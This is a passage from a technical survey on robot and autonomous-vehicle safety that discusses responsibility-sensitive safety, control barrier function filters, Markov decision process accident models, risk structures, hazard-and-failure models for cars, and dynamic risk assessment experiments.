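When the distance becomes too short, the rear car must make a "proper response", which here means braking by at least b_min after the response time. It must keep braking until the distance is safe again or it has stopped, and it may not set off while still too close. The proof that it never hits the front car is by induction. The car starts from a safe distance, and each proper response ends in a safe distance or a standstill without a collision on the way. The proof holds as long as the front car never brakes harder than b_max and never reverses. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rules for cars travelling in the same direction and towards each other.

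If all road users followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no accidents. Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, adds that the rules might at least make it easier to decide who is to blame. But avoiding blame is a weaker goal than avoiding harm. A company could satisfy the following-distance rule and still have many crashes because other drivers often brake harder than b_max. RSS partly addresses this by also requiring a car to avoid any accident it can without causing another.

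RSS is still in use. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts it to driving functions that run on computers outside the car. Communication delays add to the response time in the formula, and another 0.2 seconds in the example above raises the distance from 29 to 35 metres.

### Will the machine take the safe action?

In Tempe, the Uber car was more than 100 metres from the woman when its software first detected her. Even with Uber's limits on braking, it could have stopped in about 42 metres. The car was therefore in a safe state by Fraichard and Asama's definition for more than three seconds, but it kept driving towards her and hit her. Under that definition, a state is safe if the car and its surroundings allow a safe action, whether or not the policy takes it.

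Mitsch and colleagues handle this difference by proving either that at least one run of a control program has some property, such as reaching a destination, or that every run has it. Their proof of passive safety covers every run. The program may brake at any time but may accelerate or choose a new path only if the distance formula allows it, so it always has a way to stop and must use it when nothing else is permitted.

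The proof is about a model of the robot, and the real software and floor may differ from the model. Mitsch and colleagues therefore derive a monitor that checks the software's decisions and the robot's measured movements against the model, and triggers a stop if they don't match. The monitor helps a great deal with faulty software because it can reject a bad command before the motors carry it out. It helps less when the model makes a false assumption about people. If somebody starts running at 3 metres per second when the model allows only 1.5, the monitor can detect this only once they are already running, and the robot may by then be too close to stop in time.

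### Filtering the robot's choices

A control barrier function makes it possible to impose a safety condition on almost any policy, including a learned one. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, explain the method. Engineers define a function h of the state that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. A filter then allows only actions that satisfy

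dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The closer the robot gets to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach it, and at the boundary it may not go any further. If the policy's action meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes the nearest action that does.

For a robot driving towards a wall, let h be its distance from the wall minus a margin of half a metre, and let α(h) be h per second. The condition then limits the robot's speed in metres per second to the value of h in metres. At 3 metres from the wall, h is 2.5 metres, so the filter allows a command to drive at 2 metres per second. At 1.5 metres it cuts the command to 1 metre per second, and at 0.6 metres to 0.1 metres per second.

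If a person approaches at 1.5 metres per second instead, the limit is h minus 1.5. At a distance of 1.5 metres, the robot has to reverse at half a metre per second. If it can't reverse, no action satisfies the condition, so the filter has none to select. The filter also must not require more braking than the robot can deliver. Following the limit from 2 metres per second requires braking at up to 2 m/s², which the robot can do on the good floor but not on the slippery one.

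If h is suitable and the model is accurate, the filter allows only safe actions, so a robot that has a safe action available will take one. Updating the policy behind the filter then doesn't affect this guarantee, but it can change how often the filter intervenes, and so how often the robot depends on the model being right.

### Recent tests of safety filters

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes ten trials in which one or two pedestrians deliberately crossed the path of a wheeled robot. The robot avoided them every time, but the barrier function became slightly negative as they passed, which should not happen in theory. Possible reasons include wheels slipping in turns, noisy and delayed measurements of the pedestrians, and commands that stay fixed between calculations. The developers had trained the filter with radii 5 centimetres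 larger than those of the real robot and pedestrians, and this margin prevented collisions. *VertexCBF* (2026) appears to report the same ten trials, so they are counted only once here.

The trials show that the filter can work on real hardware, but they provide little evidence of how often it fails. Even if a quarter of such encounters ended in a collision despite the filter, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing no collisions in ten encounters.

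Yoo and colleagues tested a filter that needs only a camera and the robot's speed. In a simulation, a conventional barrier function computes safe actions from the exact positions of the robot, the obstacles and a moving person. A neural network then learns to imitate the barrier function's corrections from three recent camera images, the robot's speed and the proposed command. On a real robot among moving obstacles, the network reduced collisions and helped the navigation policies complete their tasks more often. The filter is practical and needs little hardware, but the mathematical guarantee for the barrier function in the simulation does not extend to the network.

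*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reports larger numbers, though for a robot arm. Its filter, applied to a learned policy that turns images and instructions into movements, reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 65.62% to 27.27% and raised the share in which the arm completed its task safely from 29.35% to 50.43%. Counting only episodes with recorded contact between the robot and a hazard, collisions fell from 53.85% to 13.17%. Despite this large improvement, the arm would still be far too dangerous to use near people.

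Developers are becoming careful about what they promise. *Can I join you?* (2026) uses barrier functions to move robots in a group. Its filter strictly enforces its conditions and respects the motors' limits, but the paper describes the filter as a safety intervention, not a guarantee against collisions.

### What the robot cannot see or predict

Fraichard's guarantee holds only for the information the robot has about its surroundings. In *Layered Safety*, Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a rolling ball appeared in the maps that a legged robot might use for its filter. Marking only the latest sensor readings covered 10.93% of the area the ball occupied, and a standard method that builds up confidence over time covered 24.61%. Their method covered 97.79%. With either of the first two maps, the filter could follow its rule perfectly and the robot could still hit the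 ball.

Mitsch and colleagues can add known errors to the distance. If the robot's estimate of its position may be wrong by 20 centimetres, 4.25 metres becomes 4.45. This works when the error has a limit, but not when the robot hasn't detected a person. For road vehicles, *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* finds that the probability of overlooking a hazard significantly affects safety.

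Certification reflects this weakness. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) tested a robot for a public library. The robot detected most test objects, but its camera had no safety rating, so its bumper counted as a certified safety function but its collision avoidance did not. The robot's target speed was only 0.3 metres per second when it drove itself, but it went faster under remote control and then exceeded the acceptable impact force.

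Unpredictable people cause a different difficulty, because a robot has to act before it knows what they will do. Suppose somebody stands in the middle of a corridor and may step left or right, and it is too late for the robot to stop. The robot can pass on the right if they step left, or on the left if they step right, but neither choice is safe in both cases. The robot therefore needs one plan that works for everything the person might do, which is stricter than having a plan for each possibility.

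Designers can meet it by keeping the robot out of every place that others could reach in time. *Sicherheitsbewertung von Fahrstrategien kognitiver Automobile* (Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, 2008) computes the areas that other road users could reach. Yoo and colleagues use a less cautious margin, which assumes that pedestrians change speed more readily than direction. This assumption is reasonable for someone crossing a lobby but less so for a child chasing a ball.

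### The price of caution

The distance formula also gives the robot's highest permitted speed for a given gap. With good brakes and a person who might approach at 1.5 metres per second, the robot may drive at 1.4 metres per second when the person is 3 metres away, but only at 0.19 metres per second when they are 1 metre away. Within 0.75 metres it must not move at all, because the person could reach it before it reacted. A robot could therefore never get close enough to hand a patient their medicine unless its designers assumed that the patient sits still.

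The problem is worse in crowds, where *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* (Althoff et al.) found that a robot that avoids every possible inevitable collision state has to stop and wait too often. The paper therefore accepts a certain probability of collision. On the road, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that proper responses can be "quite harsh" on comfort and fuel consumption. Wardziński made the same complaint about barriers. Calculated distances are better than one fixed region because they shrink when the vehicle slows down, but they still divide situations into two classes.

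Finding the exact boundary also takes a lot of computation. LaValle's textbook says that planners leave it out because it is too complicated. A robot's state has four quantities (two position coordinates, heading and speed), and each person adds four more for position and velocity. If each quantity is divided into 20 steps, a robot on its own has 160,000 states. With one person there are 25.6 billion, and with two about four quadrillion.

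Barrier functions avoid most of this work because the filter only has to check the present moment. *CN-CBF* (2026) tests robots in simulations where people make no attempt to avoid them. The filter runs 250 times a second and the planners 20 times, so a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 8 millimetres between the filter's decisions and 10 centimetres between a planner's. But a filter can lead a robot into a dead end, since an action that looks fine now may leave only bad ones later. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore place a planner before the fast filter to look a short way ahead. Their guarantee also requires the robot's legs to follow the speed commands accurately.

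### The wrong medicine again

The mathematics does not limit it to collisions. Engineers could replace "collision state" with any state they want to avoid, and some hazards between objects fit quite well. For a robot carrying a plastic bowl, h could be the distance between the bowl and the cooking plate minus a safe margin, if the robot recognises both.

The wrong yellow box is a much harder case. Suppose engineers define the state to avoid as the patient holding the wrong medicine. The robot can put the box back at any time before letting go of it, so every state until then is safe by the definition. This is true but useless, because the robot has no reason to put the box back. A filter would need an h that falls as the mistake gets closer to harming someone, and the robot would have to compute h from the same mistaken record that made it pick up the box. The remedy has to be a better check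 of the box, such as scanning its barcode and releasing it only if the code matches the prescription.

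## Can decisions be built into a state-transition model?

Control theory can show that a robot has a way to avoid a collision, but a hospital considering the robot may also ask how often it will hurt somebody. Answering that question requires probabilities, and those in the three-state model change whenever the robot's policy changes. Several researchers have therefore kept the model's states and transitions and tried to add the robot's decisions to them.

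### Markov decision processes

The standard tool for building decisions into a state-transition model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each state, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ if the machine takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the machine got there.

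Once somebody fixes the policy π, the machine has only one action in each state, and the process turns back into an ordinary Markov chain with

P_π(s′ | s) = P(s′ | s, π(s)).

An analyst can then calculate the accident probability as if the machine had no choices at all.

Suppose a robot cleans the floors of a railway station. It is in the safe state when nobody is within two metres, in the hazardous state when somebody is, and in the accident state once it has hit somebody. In the safe state it can clean the concourse or a side hall, and in the hazardous state it can keep going or stop. These are invented probabilities for the state one minute later:

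| Present state | Action | Safe | Hazardous | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Clean the concourse | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Safe | Clean the side hall | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Hazardous | Keep going | 0.799 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Hazardous | Stop | 0.4999 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |

Stopping makes an accident ten times less likely in any one minute, but the encounter lasts longer because the robot waits for the person to leave.

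Let a be the probability of moving from safe to hazardous, r the probability of returning, and q the probability of moving from hazardous to accident. On average the robot cleans for 1/a minutes before somebody comes close. The encounter lasts 1/(r + q) minutes and ends in an accident with probability q/(r + q), so it takes (r + q)/q encounters on average to produce one accident. The mean time to an accident is therefore

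T = (r + q)/q × (1/a + 1/(r + q)) = (a + r + q)/(a × q).

A robot that cleans the concourse and keeps going has an accident after 1/(0.2 × 0.001) = 5,000 minutes on average, or 83 hours. To find the chance of an accident in an eight-hour shift, the analyst can write P_π as a three-by-three matrix and raise it to the 480th power, once for each minute. The four possible policies give these results:

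| Where it cleans | What it does near people | Mean time to an accident | Chance of an accident per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concourse | Keeps going | 83 hours | 9% |
| Concourse | Stops | 583 hours | 1.4% |
| Side hall | Keeps going | 283 hours | 2.8% |
| Side hall | Stops | 1,833 hours | 0.4% |

The table of probabilities separates what the robot chooses from what happens next, whereas the three-state model combines both in a single accident rate for the delivery robot. If a software update makes the robot stop near people instead of driving on, the analyst can get the new accident rate from a different row, without collecting the new data that the three-state model would require.

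Designers can also use the same table to help choose a policy, but they have to specify the task as well as the danger, because the safest policy here never cleans the concourse. Gleirscher (2019), in *Risk Structures*, surveys planning methods for robots and finds that they treat risk either as something to minimise or as a limit that the plan must respect.

The weak point is the assumption that the table stays the same when the policy changes. If passengers learn that the robot always stops, they may stop making way for it. Suppose this doubles the chance that somebody comes close in the concourse, from 0.2 to 0.4 a minute. The mean time to an accident then falls from 583 hours to 375, although the robot follows the same policy.

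The calculation also assumes that the robot's software identifies the state correctly. If a robot that is supposed to stop near people overlooks them and keeps going in 5% of the minutes it spends near somebody, the mean time falls from 583 hours to about 411. An analyst can include this error if somebody knows how often it happens. Differences that the states leave out, such as whether the person two metres away is an adult or a toddler, are harder to include.

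### Risk factors with phases

A single hazardous state cannot record that a car has weak brakes and is also too close to the car in front. Mario Gleirscher, a computer scientist, replaces it with a set of risk factors. Each factor is a small transition system whose phases are inactive, active and mitigated.

When a car's brakes degrade, that factor becomes active. If the car pulls over and stops, the factor becomes mitigated, meaning the danger is contained but the brakes still don't work properly. Driving off would make it active again, and a repair would make it inactive. Some factors can skip the mitigated phase. For example, a car that is too close to the one in front can remove the danger by braking.

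Other factors, such as a severe injury, cannot be reversed in the model, and the analyst uses them to mark where the model ends. An engineer can move that boundary later by adding a mitigation. Gleirscher's historical example is the airbag, which made some collision injuries avoidable.

A risk state lists the phase of every factor, so ten factors with three phases each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Many of these make no sense, and analysts can remove them with rules such as "a collision requires a near-collision first". Gleirscher's earlier paper *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles* considers ten factors for a highly automated car, including low fuel, bad weather and an obstacle in the car's path. With a slightly different set of phases, the car could reach 7,128 states through 51,984 transitions. Considering one driving situation at a time reduces the number of states. On one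 simulated trip, the car had only nine reachable states while leaving a parking lot, where three factors mattered, but 1,323 while driving itself on the road.

The rules can also express that mitigating one danger may cause another. In Gleirscher's example, a robot tightens its grip on a slippery object to avoid dropping it, and the extra pressure damages the object. In the San Francisco accident, the car likewise caused harm by pulling over, which was meant to reduce a danger. An analyst could have written a rule for this, and the software could have checked it before the car moved, but only if "person under the car" had been on the list of factors and the car had been able to detect her.

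To plan mitigations, the software has to compare risk states and determine which are better. This is easy when every factor in one state is in a phase at least as good as in the other. When one state is better in some respects and worse in others, Gleirscher compares how severe the consequences could be. Each factor has a range of severity, and a state's range runs from the lowest to the highest value among its active factors.

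This ranking can give strange results because Gleirscher prefers a narrower severity range to a wider one that contains it, on the grounds that the narrower one leaves less uncertainty. On a scale where 1 is a scratch and 9 is a death, a state with an expected severity of 7 to 8 ranks above one of 1 to 9. A car that followed the ranking would accept an almost certain serious injury to avoid an outcome that might be trivial. The ranking also treats two independent dangers with the same range as no worse than one of them alone. Gleirscher recognises this second problem and suggests adding another factor with a higher severity that becomes active when both dangers are present.

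Risk structures can represent several dangers at once and a return to safety in more than one step, which the three-state model could not. They are qualitative, so they don't produce an accident rate. However, an analyst could use them to label the states of a Markov decision process, which Gleirscher names as one possible model of the machine's behaviour.

Gleirscher acknowledges the model's main limit, which is that it covers only risks somebody has identified as risk factors and can't be used to argue that a machine is absolutely safe. The earlier paper sorts causes into controller failures, outside disturbances, misuse by people and near-accidents. A bad decision by software that is working as designed is easy to miss because it doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, unless the analyst calls it a failure.

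### Road hazards that meet a failure

Peter Popov, a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, has worked with Intel on models for calculating accident rates. In these models, an accident requires both a road hazard and a vehicle failure.

The first version, by Buerkle and colleagues, has six states. In the first five, the car is driving normally, reacting to a hazard that doesn't exist, or facing a real hazard that it has detected in time, detected late or overlooked. The sixth is an accident, where the model stops.

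Drone recordings of traffic on German motorways at 100 to 130 km/h give an estimate of how often hazards occur. Hazards are counted whenever a car could have hit the one in front within five seconds, under cautious assumptions about braking and acceleration. By this definition, a new hazard arises about 18 seconds after the last one ends and lasts about four seconds. A car driven non-stop for 9,100 hours, a little over a year, would meet well over a million hazards.

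Nobody knew how often software turns such a hazard into an accident, so Buerkle and colleagues tried a range of values. The last two rows concern the car's safety monitors, which are supposed to ensure a correct response to a hazard that the car has detected:

| What goes wrong | How often | Chance of an accident in 9,100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Perception overlooks a hazard | 1 in 10,000 | Almost 2% |
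| Perception overlooks a hazard | 5 in 10,000 | 8% |
| Monitors fail after timely detection | 1 in 1,000,000 | Over 80% |
| Monitors fail after timely detection | 2 in 1,000,000 | Almost 100% |

The monitors matter so much because the car depends on them every time it detects a hazard. Overlooked hazards are much rarer, and in the model they usually pass without an accident. False alarms and how long the car overlooked a hazard hardly affected the result.

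The later model, in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, has eight operating conditions, the combinations of location, speed and braking described earlier. Accidents can happen only in the four braking conditions, and they count as serious if the car is driving fast and minor if it is driving slowly. If perception misses one hazard in 1,000 but nothing else fails, the chance of a serious accident in 9,100 hours is 0.1%. If perception is perfect but the driving policy fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour while the car responds to a hazard, the chance is 1.2%. Minor accidents are somewhat more likely in both cases.

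The paper concludes that the reliability of the driving policy, including its monitors, dominates.

The comparison is between a chance per hazard and a rate per hour, and its result depends on the values chosen for each. One miss in 1,000 is optimistic, since Buerkle and colleagues cite a miss rate of about one object in 100 for a good detector. At that rate, the chance of a serious accident would rise from 0.1% to about 1%, close to the figure for the policy.

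The paper also calls the unreliable policy's overall result poor. That result is a chance of just over 3% of any accident in 9,100 hours, but the paper's bound for matching an average German driver, 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour, would allow about 9% over the same period. Neither comparison is exact, because the model leaves out accidents that even perfect software couldn't avoid.

Another result is more robust. In some runs, the policy was 1,000 times more likely to fail after late detection than after timely detection, yet the overall failure rate barely changed. With one late detection in 100,000 hazards, a failure rate of 10⁻³ adds only about 10⁻⁸, compared with 10⁻⁶ from the hazards detected in time. This holds only if the two kinds of failure are both rare and don't tend to occur together. A hazard that is hard to see may also be hard to handle, and then the combination is more common than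 multiplying the two rates would predict.

The models help developers decide where to spend money. According to the later one, a developer should improve perception first for fast driving between intersections, then for fast driving through them. But these models include decisions only as failures. In the terms of a Markov decision process, the policy is already fixed as that of the human drivers in the recordings.

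### A state machine for emergency manoeuvres

A car can sometimes steer around an obstacle when it is too late to brake. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) models such a manoeuvre from the first sign of danger to what happens after a crash. It takes the hazards from the car industry's standard analysis and the unsafe commands from STPA, then connects them with a state machine.

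The machine has six states. The car moves from normal driving to the second state when it detects an obstacle, and to the third if the risk is high. In the third state, it compares the expected losses and chooses a manoeuvre, which it carries out in the fourth. If the manoeuvre succeeds, the car returns to normal driving. If it fails or takes too long, the car enters a failure state and then a final state for the response after the incident.

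The last state improves on the three-state model, which ends with the accident. But the machine has no separate state for a car with somebody underneath it, and one response that Arab and colleagues mention is an immediate pull-over, which is what injured the woman in San Francisco so badly.

The approach was tested in 1,880 simulations of a truck blocking the road at a T-junction, with different car speeds, times left before a collision and levels of road grip. On a dry road, emergency braking avoided the truck in 45% of 1,165 combinations of speed and time, and steering manoeuvres avoided it in 81%. The mean impact speed fell from 18.9 to about 9 km/h.

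In only 1.9% of the combinations, the car could not avoid the crash but could make it less severe. Arab and colleagues say this is because stopping and steering are about equally difficult at this junction, but that is hard to reconcile with how much more often steering worked than stopping.

The 81% is a share of the combinations tested, not of real emergencies on the road. With more than 1.3 seconds left, steering worked every time and braking worked 87% of the time. With 0.7 seconds or less, the best steering manoeuvre worked 27% of the time and braking 15%. If nine in ten real emergencies left more than 1.3 seconds and the rest left 0.7 seconds or less, steering would work in about 93% of them and braking in 80%. Steering's advantage would shrink from 36 percentage points to 13.

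Arab and colleagues also report that their tests covered 100% of the hazards, unsafe commands and combinations of conditions. They say the coverage of hazards and commands is complete "by construction", because the tests come from the lists of hazards and commands. But complete coverage of a list does not show what is missing from it. For example, the truck always moved at 10 km/h, and only eight tests compared narrow gaps with wide ones.

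Using the method in a real car also assumes that the car's perception can detect whether a hazard is present and that its software can estimate the probability of a loss under its existing policy. The Uber car in Tempe could not detect the hazard until it was too late. In every simulation the truck was really there, so the results don't show how often the car would swerve violently for a false alarm.

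### What does a software update do to the estimates?

An update can change where a vehicle drives, how it reacts to what it meets there, or both. The first kind of change is easier to deal with. If w_i is the share of miles that a vehicle drives in operating condition i, and p_i is the chance of an accident per mile in that condition, the overall chance per mile is

p = Σ w_i × p_i, summed over all conditions.

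In a 2026 talk, Popov points out that p can get worse even if the vehicle has had no accidents. In his illustrative example with five conditions, the most dangerous one initially accounts for 10% of the expected miles and has an accident probability of about 0.0066 per mile. One car then drives 100 miles without an accident, 45 of them in that condition. Bayesian updating lowers the estimated accident probability in every condition, but it also raises the expected share of the most dangerous one to 27.5%. The overall estimate therefore rises from about 0.0023 to 0.0030 per mile, although an analyst who ignored the conditions would have taken the 100 miles as evidence of a lower accident probability.

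An update that sends cars down different streets can have the same effect. Popov proposes combining each car's mix of driving conditions with accident data from the whole fleet. A company could then estimate the effect of new routes, or of a new city, before the cars drive there. This works if the conditions are defined in enough detail that a mile driven in any one of them is about as dangerous in the new city as in the old one.

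If the update changes how the car reacts, the values of p_i are out of date as well. The company can measure some of the new values quickly. With a hazard about every 18 seconds, a car meets 100,000 hazards in roughly 500 hours. If its perception misses one in 1,000, it will miss about 100 of them, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%, provided that someone can determine afterwards which hazards it missed.

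Measuring how often the policy fails after timely detection takes far longer. To keep accidents below 10⁻⁵ per hour at 200 hazards an hour, the policy must fail on fewer than one in 20 million hazards. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take 60 million hazards without an accident, or 300,000 hours of driving. Testing the accident rate directly, without a model, would take just as long. A fleet of 1,000 cars would have to drive non-stop for twelve and a half days after every such update.

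*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* accepts that once a company has enough data to know the accident rate precisely, feeding the same data into the model would give a less certain answer. The paper therefore recommends such models for early design, when engineers decide how reliable each part needs to be, and for predicting safety in a different environment.

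The other models need different checks after an update:

| Model | If the machine goes to different places | If the machine reacts differently |
|---|---|---|
| Markov decision process | Recalculate with the same probabilities, if they cover the new places | Recalculate, if the table includes the new actions and people behave as before |
| Risk structure | Look for new risk factors | Check that each mitigation still works and causes no new danger |
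| State machine for manoeuvres | Add new scenarios | Rerun the simulations |

Recalculating a Markov decision process is the quickest of these checks, but the answer is right only if the old probabilities still hold. Rerunning simulations takes longer, though a company could do it for every release. Popov objects that tests on selected difficult scenarios rest on unjustified assumptions, including that easy scenarios don't need testing. Popov also objects that it is unclear what safety claim such tests can support. An update that improves emergency steering could pass all 1,880 simulations and still make the car brake too late for an ordinary queue of traffic.

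## Can the machine judge risk while it operates?

Simulations and accident models help a company judge a new software version before release, but the machine will then meet combinations of people and objects that nobody simulated. In Wardziński's alternative, dynamic risk assessment, the machine estimates the risk of its present situation and of the situations that each possible action could lead to while it operates.

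### Choosing the least risky action

The machine perceives its surroundings, predicts what may follow from each action, estimates the risk of each prediction and then chooses. Suppose a hospital robot carrying hot soup detects a porter pushing a bed towards it. It can stop in the corridor, where the bed may bump into it, or move into a doorway, where somebody may come out and get scalded. With invented severities of 0.2 for the bump and 0.5 for the scald, and invented probabilities, the risks are:

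| | Stop in the corridor | Move into the doorway |
|---|---|---|
| Porter has seen the robot | 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 |
| Porter has not seen the robot | 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008 | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 |

The robot should stop if the porter has seen it and move aside otherwise. If it can't tell, stopping is better when the chance that the porter has seen it is above 50%. A barrier such as "stop when anything comes within three metres" makes the robot stop whether or not the porter has seen it. The robot could avoid guessing if the bed carried a transmitter. *Dynamic risk assessment in autonomous vehicles motion planning* discusses the uncertainty of such risk estimates and the need for vehicles to cooperate.

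The simplest rule is to choose the action a that minimises R(s, a), the estimated risk of that action in situation s. Wardziński's vehicle would also assess whether it is complying with regulations and making progress on its mission, because the least risky action is often not to set out.

This rule avoids a problem that Ertle, following Wardziński, identifies with barriers. Several barriers together can forbid every available action and leave the machine stuck in an unsafe situation, whereas a machine that compares estimated risks can always choose the action with the lowest. *Ensuring Safe Autonomy* (Wolf, 2024) describes an off-road vehicle that is climbing a slope when its collision avoidance detects an obstacle and slows it down. The vehicle loses its grip, starts to slide and may roll over. Hitting the obstacle could be less dangerous, but a rule against collisions would still forbid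 it.

To choose between actions, the robot only needs estimates that rank them correctly. If all the numbers in the table were ten times too low, the robot would still make the same choices. But it would need accurate numbers to decide whether even the best option was safe enough, or whether the soup was worth the risk.

Some of the older methods can supply such numbers. Ertle reports that Seward's group, in later work on the LUCIE excavator, proposed running a fault tree inside the control system. The fault tree would estimate the probability of toppling from observations such as the tilt of the ground and the machine's speed. The software would multiply this probability by the severity and weigh the result against the benefit of the task.

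### Two kinds of risk in one robot

In Voos and Ertle's design, the planning layer of the robot's software handles deliberative risk, the danger from decisions such as which medicine to deliver. The layer that controls movement handles physical risk. When physical risk is high, this layer lowers the robot's maximum speed and can impose a minimum distance from people.

They thought that measuring exact probabilities would take an enormous number of experiments, so they used fuzzy logic, which works with overlapping grades such as "small" and "large". One rule assigns a large deliberative risk to any plan to deliver a drug. Another reduces that risk to small if the robot is holding a yellow box and its vision system detects this with high confidence.

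A test of this approach used a Pioneer 3 DX, a wheeled research robot, fitted with a light arm. As the robot approached a person, the physical risk rose and the robot slowed down. Seven seconds into the test, it received the order to deliver the medicine. The deliberative risk was high at first because the vision system had low confidence that the box was yellow, but the risk fell as the lighting improved.

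The robot reacted sensibly to poor lighting, but the test also shows how the method could miss the original danger. Under good light, the robot could be confident that a box is yellow even if it held the wrong medicine. The box would then get a small deliberative risk, unless the rule used the barcode instead of the color.

### General principles instead of a list of situations

In their later work, Ertle and colleagues returned to calculating risk numerically, as severity multiplied by probability. They attached a formula to each general safety principle, such as the one about plastic near strong heat. When a principle applies, its formula gives the risk, for example based on the distance between a plastic bowl and the stove.

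Ertle gives an example of how to obtain such a formula. Five experts estimate the chance of a fire if a robot brings plastic to a given distance from a hot plate. At zero distance, their estimates range from 5% to 15% and average 10%. Ertle uses a cautious upper limit of about 18% instead of the average, and gives a house fire the maximum severity of 1, so the risk is 0.18. At 15 centimetres, all five estimates are zero. The upper limit allows for disagreement among the experts but not for a mistake they all make.

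One of Ertle's simulations includes a useful rule for objects that the robot can't identify. The recognition software gives a watering can a 90% chance of being metal, a 7% chance of being plastic and a 2% chance of being a petrol can. The remaining 1% counts as an unknown object, which the robot treats as lethal. This makes the robot more careful when recognition is poor, but it has no effect if the software wrongly assigns all the probability to known objects.

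### How many wrong decisions away is the hazard?

A robot should preferably also keep some distance from hazardous situations. Ertle and colleagues measure this distance in actions, using their matrix of the probabilities of moving from one situation to another. If M is this matrix and R lists the risk that each safety principle assigns to each situation, the risk n actions ahead is

Mⁿ × Rᵀ,

where Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns exchanged.

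Suppose a robot has three actions and one of them is fatal. Its risk one action ahead is 1/3, or 33%. If the robot is one action further back, and only one of its three actions leads to that position, its risk two actions ahead is 1/3 × 1/3, or 11%. A planner can add these values to a route's penalty score and so prefer routes where a single mistake does no harm.

The percentages depend on treating every allowed action in the matrix as equally likely. The real probability is zero if the planner works, because the robot never takes the fatal action, but close to one if the map wrongly shows the fatal square as the exit. The percentages also depend on how the designers count actions. Splitting the two harmless actions into nine would cut the calculated risk from 33% to 10% without making the robot any safer.

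The percentage is better read as a rough measure of how much harm a wrong decision could do. Ertle and colleagues describe the 11% in nearly these terms, as the risk of death if the robot makes two decision errors. This measure seems reasonable for choosing a route with room for mistakes, but it is useless for telling a hospital how often the robot will injure somebody.

The method was tested in an arcade game where a character has to reach a door without touching acid or a moving monster. Without the monster, the game had 23 situations. The shortest route ran beside the acid, but the planner chose a longer, nine-step route on which no single wrong move was fatal. The highest risk over the next two moves at any point on this route was 11%.

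Adding the monster and an optional emerald increased the number of situations to 816. With the two-move margin, the character waited for the monster to move away and then slipped past. Collecting the emerald this way took 42 steps, and the risk peaked at 37.5%. The planner counts one percentage point of risk as one extra step, so this plan's total was 111 points, compared with 22 for leaving the emerald behind. The emerald was therefore worth collecting only if somebody valued it at 89 points or more. For a hospital robot, somebody would have to set a similar exchange rate between injuries and delays, which is much harder to defend than in a game.

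### The robot experiment

Ertle then tried the approach on a small wheeled robot. A camera above the test area read printed markers on boxes that stood for a person, a hot plate, a power plug and other objects. The software divided the area into a 15-by-10 grid and made a new plan about once a second. The robot had no gripper, so the experimenter put the boxes on top of it.

The robot drove straight to its goal when nothing was in the way and made a detour when the experimenter added a person. When it had to carry a bowl of coffee past a person and a power plug, it found no route below the permitted risk of 0.1 until the experimenter rearranged the objects.

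In the last scene, the experimenter gave the robot a gun while a person was present, and every possible position exceeded the permitted risk. Barriers alone would have left the robot stuck, but the dynamic assessment still ranked the positions, from 0.98 beside the person to 0.64 at 18 squares away, and the robot went to the far corner. Moving away was sensible, though it is doubtful that a gun is a third less dangerous at that distance.

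These are demonstrations of single scenes. Ertle gives no error rates and does not compare the robot with a simpler method, and the markers removed the hard problem of recognising objects. In one scene, the robot's data listed cleaning solvent as toxic, but no safety principle connected toxic substances with people, so the robot could carry the solvent close to people. Ertle accepts that when a robot meets a hazard its designers left out, it may behave more dangerously with safety knowledge than without it.

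### From worst cases to current risk

Research on dynamic safety management has since extended the idea to the whole control system. *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems* describes a machine that would assess its own safety during operation and improve its performance whenever the current risk allows.

Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021) address part of this problem with SINADRA, a method for situation-aware dynamic risk assessment. They observe that existing methods typically predict others' behaviour from their movement. SINADRA adds probabilistic knowledge about the causes of people's behaviour. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked bus once in 10,000 passes on average, but once in 200 just after the doors have opened. No child is visible yet, so software that only tracks movement gives the same estimate in both cases. If it also used the open doors as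 evidence, it could raise its estimate 50-fold and slow the car early.

Wolf gives a motorway example of why this matters. A car is following another at the distance that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires when the front car suddenly changes lanes, and a broken-down truck is standing just ahead. In the earlier example at 20 metres per second, the required gap was about 29 metres, but the car would need 54 metres to stop for a stationary truck. Better risk assessment would help if the car could detect the truck past the vehicle in front or had been warned about it. Without any information about the truck, the car could only leave larger gaps everywhere, which is the worst-case driving that dynamic safety management is supposed to replace.

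### Can language models recognise the hazards?

A person has to write each of Ertle's safety principles by hand. Large language models learn a lot of general knowledge about fire, poison and electricity from text, and vision-language models can apply such knowledge to pictures. Researchers have therefore begun to use both kinds of model to identify hazards for robots.

*Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Sotomi, Kodi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a real wheeled robot could judge risk while operating in a laboratory and a hallway at New York University. One model described the camera image in words, and a language model then classified the scene as hazardous, as a conflict such as a blocked path, or as clear. The hazards were large printed pictures along the route. The system was right in 114 of 125 trials (91.2%).

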